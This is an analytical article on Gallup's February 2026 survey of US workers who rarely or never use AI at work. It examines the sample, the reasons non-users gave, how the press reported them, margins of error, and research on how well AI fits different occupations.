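# Why US workers do not use AI at work: the reasons given in Gallup's February 2026 survey

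## What did Gallup ask, and whom?

Gallup is an American company that runs opinion polls and sells advice to employers. Since 2023 it has asked US employees how often they use artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs, and in February 2026 half reported using it at least a few times a year. The other half used it once a year or less, and most of them never used it. Gallup also asked employees who rarely or never use AI why. It published the answers of those whose employers have AI tools in place. The most common answer among non-users in that group, given by 46%, was that they prefer to work the way they already do.

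Andy Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025) that when Gallup asked employees who use AI which kinds they used at work, more than six in ten named chatbots or virtual assistants. Writing and editing tools came next at 36%, and 14% named coding assistants.

### The sample

Gallup surveyed 23,717 people from February 4 to 19, 2026. All were 18 or older and worked full or part time for an organization in the United States, according to the survey note in *‘I don’t need help’*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026). Respondents filled in the questionnaire themselves on the web.

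Gallup drew these people from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 US adults that it started in 2004. People cannot sign themselves up. Gallup invites them by selecting telephone numbers and postal addresses at random. Random recruitment has become more valuable because language models can now generate survey responses that pass as human. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Christos Makridis, 2026), a study of Gallup's data by a researcher affiliated with the company, cites evidence that such fake respondents pass the usual quality checks in open online surveys at very high rates.

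But most people Gallup invites decline. In an FAQ about the panel, Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10% and the typical response rate for a 15-minute survey of members at about 40%. At those rates, roughly one in 25 of the people Gallup approaches answers a given survey, or fewer after accounting for members who drop out. People under 30, people with a high school education or less, and Black and Hispanic members leave the panel at higher rates than others.

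Gallup corrects for this by weighting, counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. According to the method statement in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that tracks workplace use, it adjusts the sample to match the population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. The population figures come from the Current Population Survey, a Census Bureau household survey.

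Weighting on those six traits cannot fully correct for a difference in another trait, such as comfort with computers. About a fifth of panel members cannot take web surveys. Gallup can reach them by mail or telephone, but it ran the workforce survey only on the web. Gallup says in its FAQ that including people without internet access is especially important when a topic may be related to internet use, as AI use at work surely is. The survey therefore probably undercounts non-users of AI slightly.

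Gallup gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 0.9 percentage points for the whole sample. By the usual convention, this means that if Gallup repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 0.9 points of the true figure. The margin is larger for smaller groups within the sample, and it does not include errors from question wording or from who agrees to take part.

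### The question and the three groups

Gallup first shows respondents a definition, which Makridis reproduces, that AI means a computer carrying out, or improving on, work that people usually do. It then asks "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role" and offers seven possible answers, which Gallup's reports sort into three groups.

| Answer | Group | Share of employees, February 2026 |
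| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily, or a few times a week | Frequent user | 28% (13% daily) |
| A few times a month, or a few times a year | Infrequent user | about 22% |
| Once a year, less often than once a year, or never | Non-user | about 50% |

Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports 13% for daily use, 28% for frequent use and 50% for use at least a few times a year. The other two shares in the table come from subtracting these figures, and they match the Associated Press's round numbers.

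A non-user in this sense may have used AI once in the past year. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* reports that in the last quarter of 2025, 49% of employees answered "never" and 46% used AI at least a few times a year. That leaves about 5% in between, so roughly nine in ten non-users never use AI at work.

Gallup counted 50% of employees as AI users, a record for its surveys and up from 46% a quarter earlier. The share had risen slightly to 53% by August. The count is broad enough to include someone who asked a chatbot for help with three emails in a year.

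The definition on the screen is broad enough to include a spam filter or a route planner, but respondents probably do not read it that way. Jones (2025), in *Gallup Survey*, reported on a poll by Gallup and the investor Telescope in which nearly all Americans used products containing AI every week and 64% did not realize it. That poll concerned everyday products rather than work, but the same lack of awareness would lead some workers to be counted as non-users even though their office software runs on AI.

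### How Gallup decides that an employer has AI

Gallup reports the reasons for non-use only for employees whose organizations make AI available. According to its method statement, this group consists of employees who answered yes when asked whether their employer, as far as they knew, had introduced AI to improve the way it works. In February, 41% said yes, three points more than in the previous quarter.

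About one in five employees did not know whether their organization had AI. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* describes that share as unchanged from quarter to quarter. Gallup added "don't know" as an answer in August 2025. Before then, employees had to pick yes or no, which Kemp says pushed those who were unsure to guess. In May 2025, 44% said yes and 56% said no. In August, 37% said yes, 40% said no and 23% did not know. Gallup warns against comparing figures from before and after the change. The new option showed that 26% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) did not know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders.

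Those who do answer yes or no can be mistaken. In 2024, 93% of the human resources chiefs at Fortune 500 companies told Gallup that their organization had begun using AI, while 33% of all US employees said the same of theirs, according to Kate Den Houter in *AI in the Workplace*. The comparison is loose, because most Americans work for smaller employers, but a gap of 60 points suggests that many employees did not know their organization had begun using AI.

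Surveys of businesses give lower figures. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses firms' own reports from November 2025 to January 2026, puts AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Even the weighted figure is below the 41% of employees who told Gallup a few weeks later that their organization had AI.

Gaps like this are normal in surveys of AI use. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of work-related AI adoption in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's explanations include question wording, how substantial a use must be to count, and differences in what respondents know. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes most of the gap between worker and firm surveys to measurement.

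Even a correct "yes" to whether an employer has adopted AI can mislead, because the worker who gives it may have no AI tool to use or refuse. For example, a hospital may use AI software in its billing office but provide none to a nurse on its wards.

The restriction to AI-adopting organizations also makes the group much smaller. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that in organizations that make AI available, 46% of individual contributors are frequent users, and the share is higher among project managers, managers and leaders. So at most 54% of employees in those organizations can be non-users. If these are the same organizations that 41% of employees said had adopted AI, then at most 22% of the workforce (54% of 41%) are non-users with AI available. Non-users make up 50% of the whole workforce, so the published reasons cover fewer than half of the Americans who do not use AI at work.

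Twenty-two percent of the sample is about 5,200 people, which would give a margin of error of about 2 points. The actual group is smaller, because some of those 5,200 are infrequent users, so its margin is wider. The margin may be wider still, because Makridis puts the number of people who answer the AI questions at roughly 10,000 a quarter. A three-point gap between two reasons is therefore weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

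### How the results came out

Gallup published the February results in April 2026 in two articles by Kemp. The first covered the growth of AI use and changes in staffing, and the second covered how employees who use AI differ from those who do not. Most readers will have seen the numbers in press reports, which left out some of the conditions that apply to them.

On the morning of April 13, Semafor published an exclusive on the survey, *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026). It reported that nearly half of the workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security, but did not say that the figures cover only nonusers whose employers provide AI. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026), published the same day, focused on the gap between bosses and staff.

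The Associated Press story kept the restriction in its text but not in its headlines. One outlet's headline was *As AI use increases at work, many employees still choose not to use it*, which presents all non-use as a choice. Fortune's headline referred to "AI resisters". Yet all three workers in the story use AI: a social worker looks up health care resources with it, a lawyer has ChatGPT soften her letters, and a contract administrator uses it every week for mundane tasks but prefers to make her own slides.

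Gallup has a commercial stake in the subject. Its sales page *AI Adoption* offers employers data and consulting to speed up their staff's use of AI, and Kemp's second article ends with an invitation to "Help your employees move from AI hesitation to consistent use." Jones also reported that Gallup and Microsoft, which sells AI tools to businesses, were about to launch a survey on AI in more than 140 countries.

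This is a reason to read the article's interpretation with some care, but not to distrust the counts, which come from the same panel and methods as Gallup's other workforce research. Kemp treats non-use largely as a hesitation that good management can remove, and the article's remedies, such as support from managers and clear expectations, are close to what Gallup sells.

### Non-use and refusal

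Gallup counts as non-users everyone who used AI at work no more than once a year, whatever the reason. "Hesitation" and "refusal" are poor descriptions of many of them, because a large part of the American workforce drives, lifts, cooks, cleans or cares for people, and may have no occasion to use AI.

AI use across jobs closely follows that divide. By Kemp's figures, 66% of employees in remote-capable jobs (mostly desk jobs that a person could reasonably do from elsewhere) used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, compared with 32% in all other jobs. Makridis breaks down the early 2026 data by occupation. In computing and mathematical occupations, about 57% were frequent users and another 24% infrequent users, which leaves roughly a fifth as non-users. In personal care and in transport and moving, fewer than 15% were frequent users and fewer than 10% infrequent users, so at least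 three quarters were non-users. Stubbornness or principle probably doesn't explain so large a gap between programmers and truck drivers or home-care aides. Kemp acknowledges in the second article that current AI has less to offer some occupations than others.

Looking only at organizations that have adopted AI excludes some of the people who have no occasion to use it. Some remain because the criterion is whether the employer has adopted AI, not whether the employee's own tasks call for it.

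A fair number of non-users also lack the settled stance that "refusal" suggests. Makridis followed the same employees from one survey to the next between 2023 and early 2026. Of those who were non-users in one survey, 75.4% were still non-users in the next, 16.2% had become infrequent users and 8.4% frequent users. Among infrequent users, 17.5% had become non-users. The time between surveys varied from a few months to a year or more, so these figures do not convert neatly into a yearly rate, and some of the changes probably come from people answering a little differently on a different day.

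## What reasons did non-users give, and how many gave each?

In organizations that make AI available, 46% of non-users told Gallup that they prefer to keep working the way they do now. Of the same group, 43% were ethically opposed to using AI, 43% had concerns about privacy and security, and 39% did not believe AI could help with their work. Kemp compares these answers with those of infrequent users in organizations that also have AI. O'Brien and Sanders give rounded figures for two more reasons in their Associated Press story.

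| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer their current way of working | 46% | 36% | 10 |
| Concerned about data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 |
| Have used AI at work and do not find it helpful | about 25% | – | – |
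| Do not feel prepared to use AI effectively | about 20% | – | – |
| Fear being replaced | – | – | – |

A dash means that none of the articles gives the figure in its text. None gives any figure for fear of being replaced. Jones lists it among the reasons employees cited. O'Brien and Sanders write only that it was "less of a reason" for going without AI, which suggests a low share, perhaps below the smallest they report, the roughly 20% who feel unprepared.

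The same Associated Press sentence leads into a different finding, that 18% of workers think technology is at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. This figure covers all US workers, including those who use AI every day, and comes from a question about the future of their jobs, not about why they avoid AI, so it is not the missing figure.

### Most non-users probably gave several reasons

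The first four percentages for non-users add up to 171%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason. The average non-user gave 1.7 of those four reasons, or about 2.2 of all six counting the two rounded figures. At least 24% of non-users must have given two or more of the first four reasons. The true share is surely much higher, because that minimum assumes that everyone who gave more than one gave all four.

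A single row therefore doesn't show how many non-users would start using AI if their employer resolved that concern. A company that resolved every worry about data privacy would win over fewer than 43% of its non-users, because many of those with privacy concerns would still prefer their current methods or object on ethical grounds.

The percentages also don't show how much each reason mattered to the people who chose it. Someone who picks privacy as an afterthought counts as much as someone who avoids AI for that reason alone. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), by comparison, reports how many people who never use chatbots call a given reason a major one.

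Two of the answers concern usefulness. A person can believe that AI would not help without ever having tried it, while the answer "have used AI at work and do not find it helpful" is based on experience. The share of non-users who doubt that AI can help but did not report an unhelpful trial is between 14%, if everyone who gave the second answer also gave the first, and 39%, if nobody gave both.

The quarter of non-users who tried AI and found it unhelpful are also evidence that not using it is sometimes a considered decision. Most of them have probably given it up completely, since most non-users never use AI at work.

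O'Brien and Sanders give the example of Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana who tried AI for legal research and found that it made up information, even in tools built for legal work. But Bloch still uses ChatGPT for letters and emails, so Gallup would probably count her as a user. The survey records reasons by person rather than by task, so it has no obvious place for someone who finds AI useless for research but handy for correspondence.

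### Ethics and usefulness separate the two groups most

Non-users gave each of the four main reasons more often than infrequent users did. The infrequent users' percentages add up to 121%, or an average of 1.2 reasons per person, compared with 1.7 for non-users. Some of the difference in each row may therefore be because non-users tended to give more reasons overall.

One way to allow for this is to multiply each of the infrequent users' percentages by about 1.4, so that they add up to the same total as the non-users'. Ethical opposition would then be 35%, compared with 43% among non-users, and doubt about usefulness would be 31%, compared with 39%. Preference for current methods would be 51%, compared with 46% among non-users, and privacy concerns would be 54%, compared with 43%. Ethics and usefulness therefore still stand out among non-users after the adjustment. Privacy, the most common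 reason among infrequent users, makes up a smaller share of non-users' answers.

Kemp concludes that concerns about usefulness and ethics "remain the most significant barriers to initial adoption." This conclusion must be based on differences between non-users and people who have started using AI, since more non-users chose their current way of working as a reason than chose either of these concerns. That is reasonable, because if privacy worries, for example, are almost as common among people who have started using AI as among those who have not, then privacy worries alone can't be what keeps people from starting.

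There are at least two problems with treating these differences as causes, though. First, using AI can change people's attitudes. Someone who tries it and gets a decent memo will stop believing that it cannot help, and may also become less inclined to call it unethical. A survey taken at one moment would show the same pattern whether the objection prevented use or use weakened the objection. Second, the two groups do different jobs. A roofer and an accountant may both doubt that AI can help them, and each may be right or wrong about their own work.

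The question also means something different to each group, since non-users are explaining why they do not use AI and infrequent users why they do not use it more. Somewhat surprisingly, 25% of infrequent users say they are ethically opposed, even though they use AI at work at least a few times a year. Their employer may require it, or they may object only to some uses.

Kemp gives reasons only for the two groups that use AI little or not at all. A comparison with frequent users would help show which reasons are barriers. If frequent users had privacy concerns as often as non-users, for example, privacy would look even less like a barrier.

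### How many workers are ethically opposed non-users?

Among non-users in organizations that have adopted AI, 43% are ethically opposed to using it. This figure doesn't cover non-users in other organizations, so multiplying it by the half of US workers who are non-users (21.5%) does not give the share of all workers who avoid AI and object to it on ethical grounds.

A better estimate needs three numbers. Kemp reported that 41% of employees in February said their organization had adopted AI. Among non-users in those organizations, 43% were ethically opposed. The very share of employees in those organizations who are non-users is missing, so estimating it requires an assumption.

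Frequent use in these organizations ranges from 46% among individual contributors to 67% among leaders, according to Kemp. Individual contributors far outnumber leaders, so a reasonable guess is that about 50% of all employees there are frequent users. The rest are infrequent users and non-users. Across the workforce, about 22% of employees are infrequent users. If that share is between 15% and 30% in AI-adopting organizations, non-users make up between 20% and 35% of their employees.

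Ethically opposed non-users as a share of all workers are then 0.41 × (non-users' share) × 0.43:

| Assumed share of non-users in AI-adopting organizations | These non-users as a share of all workers | Those ethically opposed, as a share of all workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| 28% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| 35% | 14.4% | 6.2% |

So about 3.5% to 6% of US workers are non-users who are ethically opposed to AI and whose organization has it. The mistaken calculation gives a figure three to six times as large. Based on the middle column, the published reasons cover only a sixth to three tenths of the Americans who do not use AI at work.

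Kemp's figures leave out workers whose employers have no AI and the one in five who do not know whether their organization has it. Many in the first group and some in the second may also object to AI, so the figures do not estimate how many workers object to it overall.

The estimate also leaves out ethically opposed people who use AI anyway. If infrequent users are 15% to 30% of employees in AI-adopting organizations, and 25% of them are ethically opposed, the opposed users add another 1.5% to 3% of all workers. On these assumptions, between a fifth and almost half of the ethically opposed employees in the two groups use AI at least a few times a year.

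The group the question covers has also been growing. The share of employees who say their organization has adopted AI rose to 47% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kemp, and Gallup puts it at 49% as of August. Later adopters may employ different kinds of workers than early adopters, so the February percentages may not hold for the larger group.

### What the press reports blurred

The Semafor article leaves out the restriction to AI-adopting organizations, which can lead readers to make the mistaken calculation above. Its main sentence is also ambiguous. Jones writes that nearly half of non-users have ethical objections to AI "or concerns about data privacy and security", which a reader would naturally take to mean that nearly half have at least one of the two.

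Gallup's figures do not support that reading. Each concern separately drew 43% of non-users, so the share with at least one is 86% minus the share with both, who would otherwise be counted twice. The total would be 43% if exactly the same people had both concerns, 86% if nobody had both, and about 68% if having one made the other no more or less likely. People who distrust AI on one ground probably tend to distrust it on others, which would pull the figure below 68%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 43%. Jones most likely meant that nearly half gave each reason, which would have been correct for the group Gallup covered.

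The article also says that 65% of employees who use AI reported positive outcomes on their work, but Kemp's 65% is the share of all employees in AI-adopting organizations, including non-users, who say AI has improved their productivity and efficiency. The figure for users alone is probably a little lower, since O'Brien and Sanders report that among people who use AI at least a few times a year, about seven in ten leaders but just over half of individual contributors say it has made them more efficient.

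The wording of the question may partly explain why non-users credited AI with making them more productive. Makridis quotes a Gallup question that asks what type of impact respondents think AI tools "will have" on their productivity. If the February survey used the same wording, some of the 65% were predicting a future effect. Non-users may also benefit from software they do not think of as AI, or from colleagues who use AI.

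Jones adds that only 21% of AI users call the effect transformational. Kemp says that only about one in ten employees in AI-adopting organizations strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done there. Kemp's article also has a 21% figure, but for a different measure, the share of leaders using AI who report an extremely positive effect on their productivity. Jones may have confused the two measures or may have had numbers from Gallup that Kemp left out.

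Jones goes further and concludes that executives' efforts to address employees' concerns "have fallen short." Testing whether those efforts changed anything would require results from an earlier round of the same question and some measure of what executives had tried, and the article includes neither.

The Associated Press story is more careful. O'Brien and Sanders correctly attribute the productivity figure to workers whose organizations have adopted AI. They also sensibly round 43%, 43% and 39% to "about 4 in 10", given how uncertain the exact figures are.

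They are unclear in one place. They write that employees may not adopt AI even when their company makes it available, then immediately report that about half of US employees use AI once a year or not at all. That figure covers all US employees. Among those whose company makes AI available, the share is probably between 20% and 35%, on the assumptions above, but a reader could easily conclude that it is half.

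The opening also says that many non-users "prefer to work without [AI]". The survey answer was that they prefer to keep working the way they do now. These may mean the same thing for someone who dislikes AI, but a person can be content with their current methods and have no opinion about AI.

### Is 46% clearly more than 43%?

Preference for current ways of working is the most common reason, by three points. Whether that lead is real depends on the margin of error for non-users in AI-adopting organizations. That margin is not in the text of the articles, but it can be estimated from the margin for the whole survey.

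For a result near 50%, a simple random sample of 23,717 people would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 23,717), or 0.64 points. Gallup reports a margin of 0.9 points. Such a gap is usually due mainly to weighting, which makes results vary more from one sample to the next. The design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins, is (0.9 ÷ 0.64)², or about 2, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample half its size.

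If a quarter of employees in AI-adopting organizations are non-users, the sample includes about 2,400 of these non-users (23,717 × 0.41 × 0.25). If the design effect is also the same for them as for everyone else, their margin of error is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400), or about 2.8 points. The 46% could plausibly be from 43% to 49%, and each 43% from 40% to 46%.

Because both percentages come from the same respondents, overlapping ranges are not enough to show whether the 3-point lead could be due to sampling error. That depends on the margin of error for the difference between the percentages, which in turn depends on how many people gave both reasons. If the two answers were unrelated, that margin would be about 4 points, which is larger than the lead. The lead would be clear only if at least seven in ten of the people with privacy concerns also preferred their current way of working. That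 is possible, but there is no sign of so large an overlap in the published figures.

The group may also be smaller than 2,400. If only the 10,000 or so people whom Makridis counts answered the AI questions, the group would have about 1,000 people and a margin of error of 4.3 points. The order of the top three reasons is therefore uncertain. Preference for current methods probably outranks doubt about usefulness, since it leads by 7 points, but the evidence would be weak with only 1,000 respondents.

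The differences between non-users and infrequent users are more reliable. The margin of error for a difference between the two groups is roughly 4 points if each has 2,400 people, and 6 points if each has 1,000. The differences of 18 points on ethics, 17 on usefulness and 10 on preference for current methods exceed both margins. The 5-point difference on privacy exceeds only the smaller one, so privacy concerns may be just as common among infrequent users as among non-users.

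## Do non-users prefer to work without AI, or does AI not fit their work?

Three of the answers in Gallup's February survey concern the work itself: preferring one's current way of working (46%), not believing AI can help (39%), and having tried AI without finding it helpful (about a quarter). A warehouse worker who sees no use for a chatbot could truthfully choose the first two, and a bookkeeper who tried one and went back to a spreadsheet could choose all three.

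The published percentages do not show how many non-users both prefer their current methods and doubt that AI can help. If everyone who doubts that AI can help also prefers their current methods, only 7% of non-users prefer those methods without having that doubt. If nobody gave both answers, the share is 46%. So the stated preference could be mostly a belief that AI can't help, or it could be a preference in the ordinary sense.

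### Few non-users call habit their main reason

In an earlier survey, Gallup asked people who do not use AI in their role for their main reason. Kemp reported in *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption* that 44% did not believe AI could assist with their work, and 16% had no access to AI tools at their organization. Only 11% gave an answer that Kemp summarizes as resistance to changing how they do their job. Another 10% did not know how to use AI tools, 8% felt unsafe using them, and 10% had another reason.

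When non-users gave a single reason, four times as many cited doubt about AI's usefulness as cited habit, but when they could give several, habit was ahead by seven points. The groups differ because the earlier question went to all non-users, while the February figures cover only those whose employers have AI. Leaving out the 16% of the earlier group who lacked access makes little difference, since doubt then accounts for about 53% of the remaining answers and habit for about 13%.

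Wording probably matters too. People are more willing to say they prefer their current way of working than to call themselves resistant to change, if the survey used a phrase close to that. Kemp's list of main reasons also has no ethical answer, so people with an ethical objection may have had to choose something else. Even so, wording alone is unlikely to explain a four-to-one ratio. Many people who chose the preference answer in February probably also had a more specific reason.

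But some workers who use AI occasionally, and don't doubt that it can help, would still rather do most of their work without it. Among infrequent users, 36% prefer their current way of working and 22% doubt that AI can help, so at least 14% prefer their current way without doubting that AI can help.

### What a preference can contain

In Makridis's simple model, a worker chooses what fraction of tasks, *a*, to do with AI. Using AI brings a benefit *B* per task, but experimenting and adjusting have a cost *c(a)*, which rises faster as *a* increases. The worker chooses the *a* that maximizes *a × B − c(a)*. If even a small first step would cost more than the benefit it brings, the worker does best not to use AI at all.

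Makridis assumes that workers are identical and that *B* depends on the employer, for example on how well it has built AI into existing work. But *B* also varies between jobs, and *c* varies between people. One non-user may therefore have nothing to gain from AI, while another would gain something, but too little to justify the effort of learning to use it.

Suppose learning to use AI well takes five hours, and it then saves someone ten minutes on each report, after allowing for checking. A person who writes the report every week recovers those five hours after 30 weeks. Someone who writes it once a month needs two and a half years, and the software will have changed by then, so it is sensible for them to prefer working without AI.

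A person working from habit never compares working with AI to working without it. Pride in a skill changes that comparison, because someone who enjoys doing a task well loses something by handing it over, even if AI is faster.

Thuy Pisone, the contract administrator in the Associated Press story, seems to have more than one of these motives. Colleagues told her that AI could put together her PowerPoint slides. She told O'Brien and Sanders that she was "a little biased" and did not need help, because "it took me time to hone up my skill." That is partly pride, but her skill also makes her faster, which leaves less time for AI to save. Her skill is therefore a reason to refuse AI, though the hours she spent learning it are not in themselves a reason, since she can't get them back whichever method she uses.

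Elizabeth Bloch, the lawyer who found invented material when she tried AI for legal research, would have to look up every case the tool gave her, because a judge can penalize a lawyer for a made-up citation. This checking uses up much of the time saved. Bloch also expects lawyers who were already bad at finding case law to get less reliable results from AI, because they will write the wrong prompts.

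Both women use AI for other tasks, and two people in a news story cannot show how common their reasons are.

These motives are also hard to separate in larger surveys. An Italian survey of chatbot use, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), divided 373 non-users into two groups. About 40% did not know that chatbots existed or could not use them. The other 60% were deliberate non-users, a category that combines preference with a perceived lack of usefulness. Just under a third of the deliberate non-users said they had no interest at all in future use, so most had not ruled it out. The survey was not limited to work.

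A Danish survey is the best evidence that people can see a benefit in AI and still not act on it. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a survey, taken about a year after ChatGPT's release, of 18,000 workers in 11 occupations that it was well placed to help. On average, the workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time for more than a third of their tasks. Yet 50% to 60% of those who thought it could halve the time for a given task did not intend to use it, according to an article by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

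Humlum and Vestergaard then gave a random group of workers expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save on their tasks, but this made no meaningful difference to how many used it. They concluded that employers' restrictions and a need for training were the main obstacles. The tools have changed a great deal since, but the result is still a reason not to assume that non-users would start if someone explained the benefits.

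### How researchers estimate whether AI fits a job

A worker who says AI cannot help may be right. One way to check is to compare AI use with occupational exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current generative AI could do or speed up. Researchers base this estimate on the occupation's tasks, not on whether its workers use AI.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, uses an index that works as follows:

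1. The starting point is a list of work tasks from an international survey of adult skills, which also records how often each worker does them.
2. Language models rate each task by whether a language model, alone or inside other software, could meaningfully cut the time it takes.
3. The ratings, weighted by how often a worker does each task, give that worker a score. Workers in the top fifth count as highly exposed.
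4. An occupation's exposure is the share of its workers who are highly exposed.

Computing professionals and technicians score highest, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals. Refuse workers and food preparation assistants are among the lowest. Henseke found much the same pattern with scores that people had assigned, so the result does not seem to depend on using language models to rate what language models can do.

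The index gives everyone in a broad occupation the same score, so a lawyer who drafts contracts all day is rated the same as one who is mostly in court. Another limit of the index is that a tool can cut the time a task takes without doing the task well enough for the person responsible.

Henseke compared the index with answers from 36,644 workers in 35 European countries, given in face-to-face interviews mostly in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work, ranging from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

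Poor fit could therefore explain almost all the non-use in occupations with the least to gain from AI. It is a much weaker explanation in those with the most to gain, where about three quarters of workers did not use AI. The technology was new and use has grown since, so the proportion of non-users must be smaller now.

Some of the link between exposure and AI use also reflects who holds the exposed jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 10.1-point rise in the chance of using AI. The rise was 6.6 points after Henseke controlled for education, seniority and computer use, and 4.9 points with controls added for industry and type of employment.

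People in the same occupation, with the same exposure to AI, also differed in whether they used it. The link between exposure and use was stronger for workers with degrees, for those whose own tasks involved more abstract thinking, and for those with more say in decisions at work. Abstract tasks are arguably still a matter of fit, since they are the part of the job AI can help with. The effects of having a degree or more say in decisions are harder to explain by fit. In the most exposed occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupations. In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used it.

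### Who uses AI in the United States

AI use in the US follows roughly the same pattern. The figures below are for early 2026. Those by role come from Kemp and cover organizations that make AI available. The rest come from Makridis and cover all employees.

| Group | Frequent users |
| --- | --- |
| Leaders, where AI is available | 67% |
| Managers, where AI is available | 52% |
| Individual contributors, where AI is available | 46% |
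| Technology | about 60% |
| Finance, insurance, real estate and consulting | 43–47% |
| Education | about 30% |
| Retail and sales | about 20% |
| Hospitality, travel and food | about 15% |
| Household income of $180,000 or more | about 46% |
| Household income of $90,000 to $119,900 | about 26% |
| Household income under $48,000 | about 19% |

Kemp attributes the gap in AI use between roles to what the jobs involve, since leaders spend more time writing, planning and analyzing. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of all leaders and 26% of all individual contributors were frequent users in the second quarter of 2026, a ratio of about two to one. Access also matters, because the ratio is about one and a half to one where AI is available. Leaders tend to have more freedom over how they work too, and Kemp's figures cannot separate the effect of that freedom from the effect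 of the job's content.

The income pattern probably has more to do with jobs than with money. About 20% of workers in households earning $48,000 to $89,900 use AI frequently, almost the same rate as in lower-income households. Use rises only above that range, where professional jobs are more common. Makridis measures household income, so a low-paid worker with a well-paid spouse also counts as well off. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey with the polling firm Ipsos, found a similar divide by type of job, with 54% of white-collar workers using AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

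Poor fit cannot fully explain non-use here either. Almost a fifth of employees in technology do not use AI, even though it has more obvious uses there than in any other industry. The share is about the same in computing occupations.

Kemp notes that non-users' doubts are consistent with indices of exposure, but this is true only in the sense that groups with less exposure use AI less. Kemp does not break the reasons down by occupation, so the figures don't show how many of the 39% are care aides and machine operators, who are probably right about their own work, and how many are accountants and analysts, who are more likely to be mistaken.

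Some evidence suggests that people who have not used AI underrate it. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, published in 2025, found that 68% of employees who had used AI to interact with customers said it had a positive effect on the interactions, while only 13% of employees who had not used it this way expected such an effect. The 55-point gap is substantial, although the employees who used AI may have had customers with simpler questions. Even among AI users, only 16% strongly agreed that the tools their organization provided were useful for their work.

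### What users say they gain

In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup asked AI users what they used AI for and whether it had improved their productivity. Kemp reports these results:

| Use | Share of AI users who use it this way | Share of those who say AI has helped their productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and editing | 51% | 68% |
| Search or research | 49% | 65% |
| Data science or analytics | 18% | 75% |
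| Slides and presentations | 17% | 76% |
| Coding assistance | 16% | 77% |
| Automation | 16% | 77% |

The most common uses of AI have the lowest ratings, so someone who first tries it on an email or a web search may be starting where it helps least. Pisone's slides are near the top of the ratings and Bloch's research is at the bottom, so on this evidence Bloch has a better case for not using AI than Pisone does. But 83% of AI users don't use it to make slides either, though many of them never make slides at all.

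The ratings show how many people who use AI for coding say that AI has helped their productivity, but not whether it helped with the coding itself. These people may also use AI for many other things, and people with more uses were much more likely to report a benefit. Among those with one or two uses, 45% did, compared with 90% of those with seven or more.

Kemp warns that this relationship does not prove that using AI for more tasks makes people more productive. Employees who find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it, and some jobs offer more opportunities to do so than others. Jeffrey Jones (2026) adds in Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already.

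The ratings also leave out people who stopped using AI. Makridis found that 7% of frequent users had become non-users by the next survey they answered, less than half the rate among infrequent users. If disappointed users quit, the remaining users will look satisfied whether or not AI suits most people who try it.

Even among workers who use AI, the benefit depends on the job. About six in ten AI users in managerial, health care and technology jobs told Gallup in February that it had improved their productivity, compared with 45% of those in service jobs, according to O'Brien and Sanders. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. A nurse or shop manager who spends half an hour a day writing can save at most that half hour by using AI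 to write.

### Why a trial can disappoint

A job can suit AI even if the first result is poor. For *Context Collapse* (2026), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada, including a physician, an accountant, a pharmacist and an animator. The researchers asked what had frustrated them about AI and had them demonstrate how they used it.

The tools often missed facts about the situation that a colleague would have taken for granted. A radiologist asking about a middle-aged man received suggestions that applied to children. A research analyst looking for doctors who had worked in nuclear medicine kept getting physicists, apparently because they also had the title "doctor". A biologist found that a chatbot kept recommending one laboratory technique because he had once mentioned it. Each had to do extra work to correct the tool or get around it.

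The interviewees coped partly by using AI for tasks where a rough result would do or where there was no single right answer, as in brainstorming or planning a lesson. The analyst asked for eight-sentence summaries and cut them to two or three by hand. Bloch also distinguishes tasks like writing a tactful letter, which can take many forms and she can judge at a glance, from questions with one right answer, such as whether a court case exists.

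Moss and colleagues chose these 15 people from 235 eligible volunteers partly because they used AI often, so the study cannot show how many non-users gave up for such reasons. The participants kept using AI, but someone with less patience or less need could reasonably have stopped after the first irrelevant answer and told Gallup that AI was not helpful.

### Is a judgment based on an older model still right?

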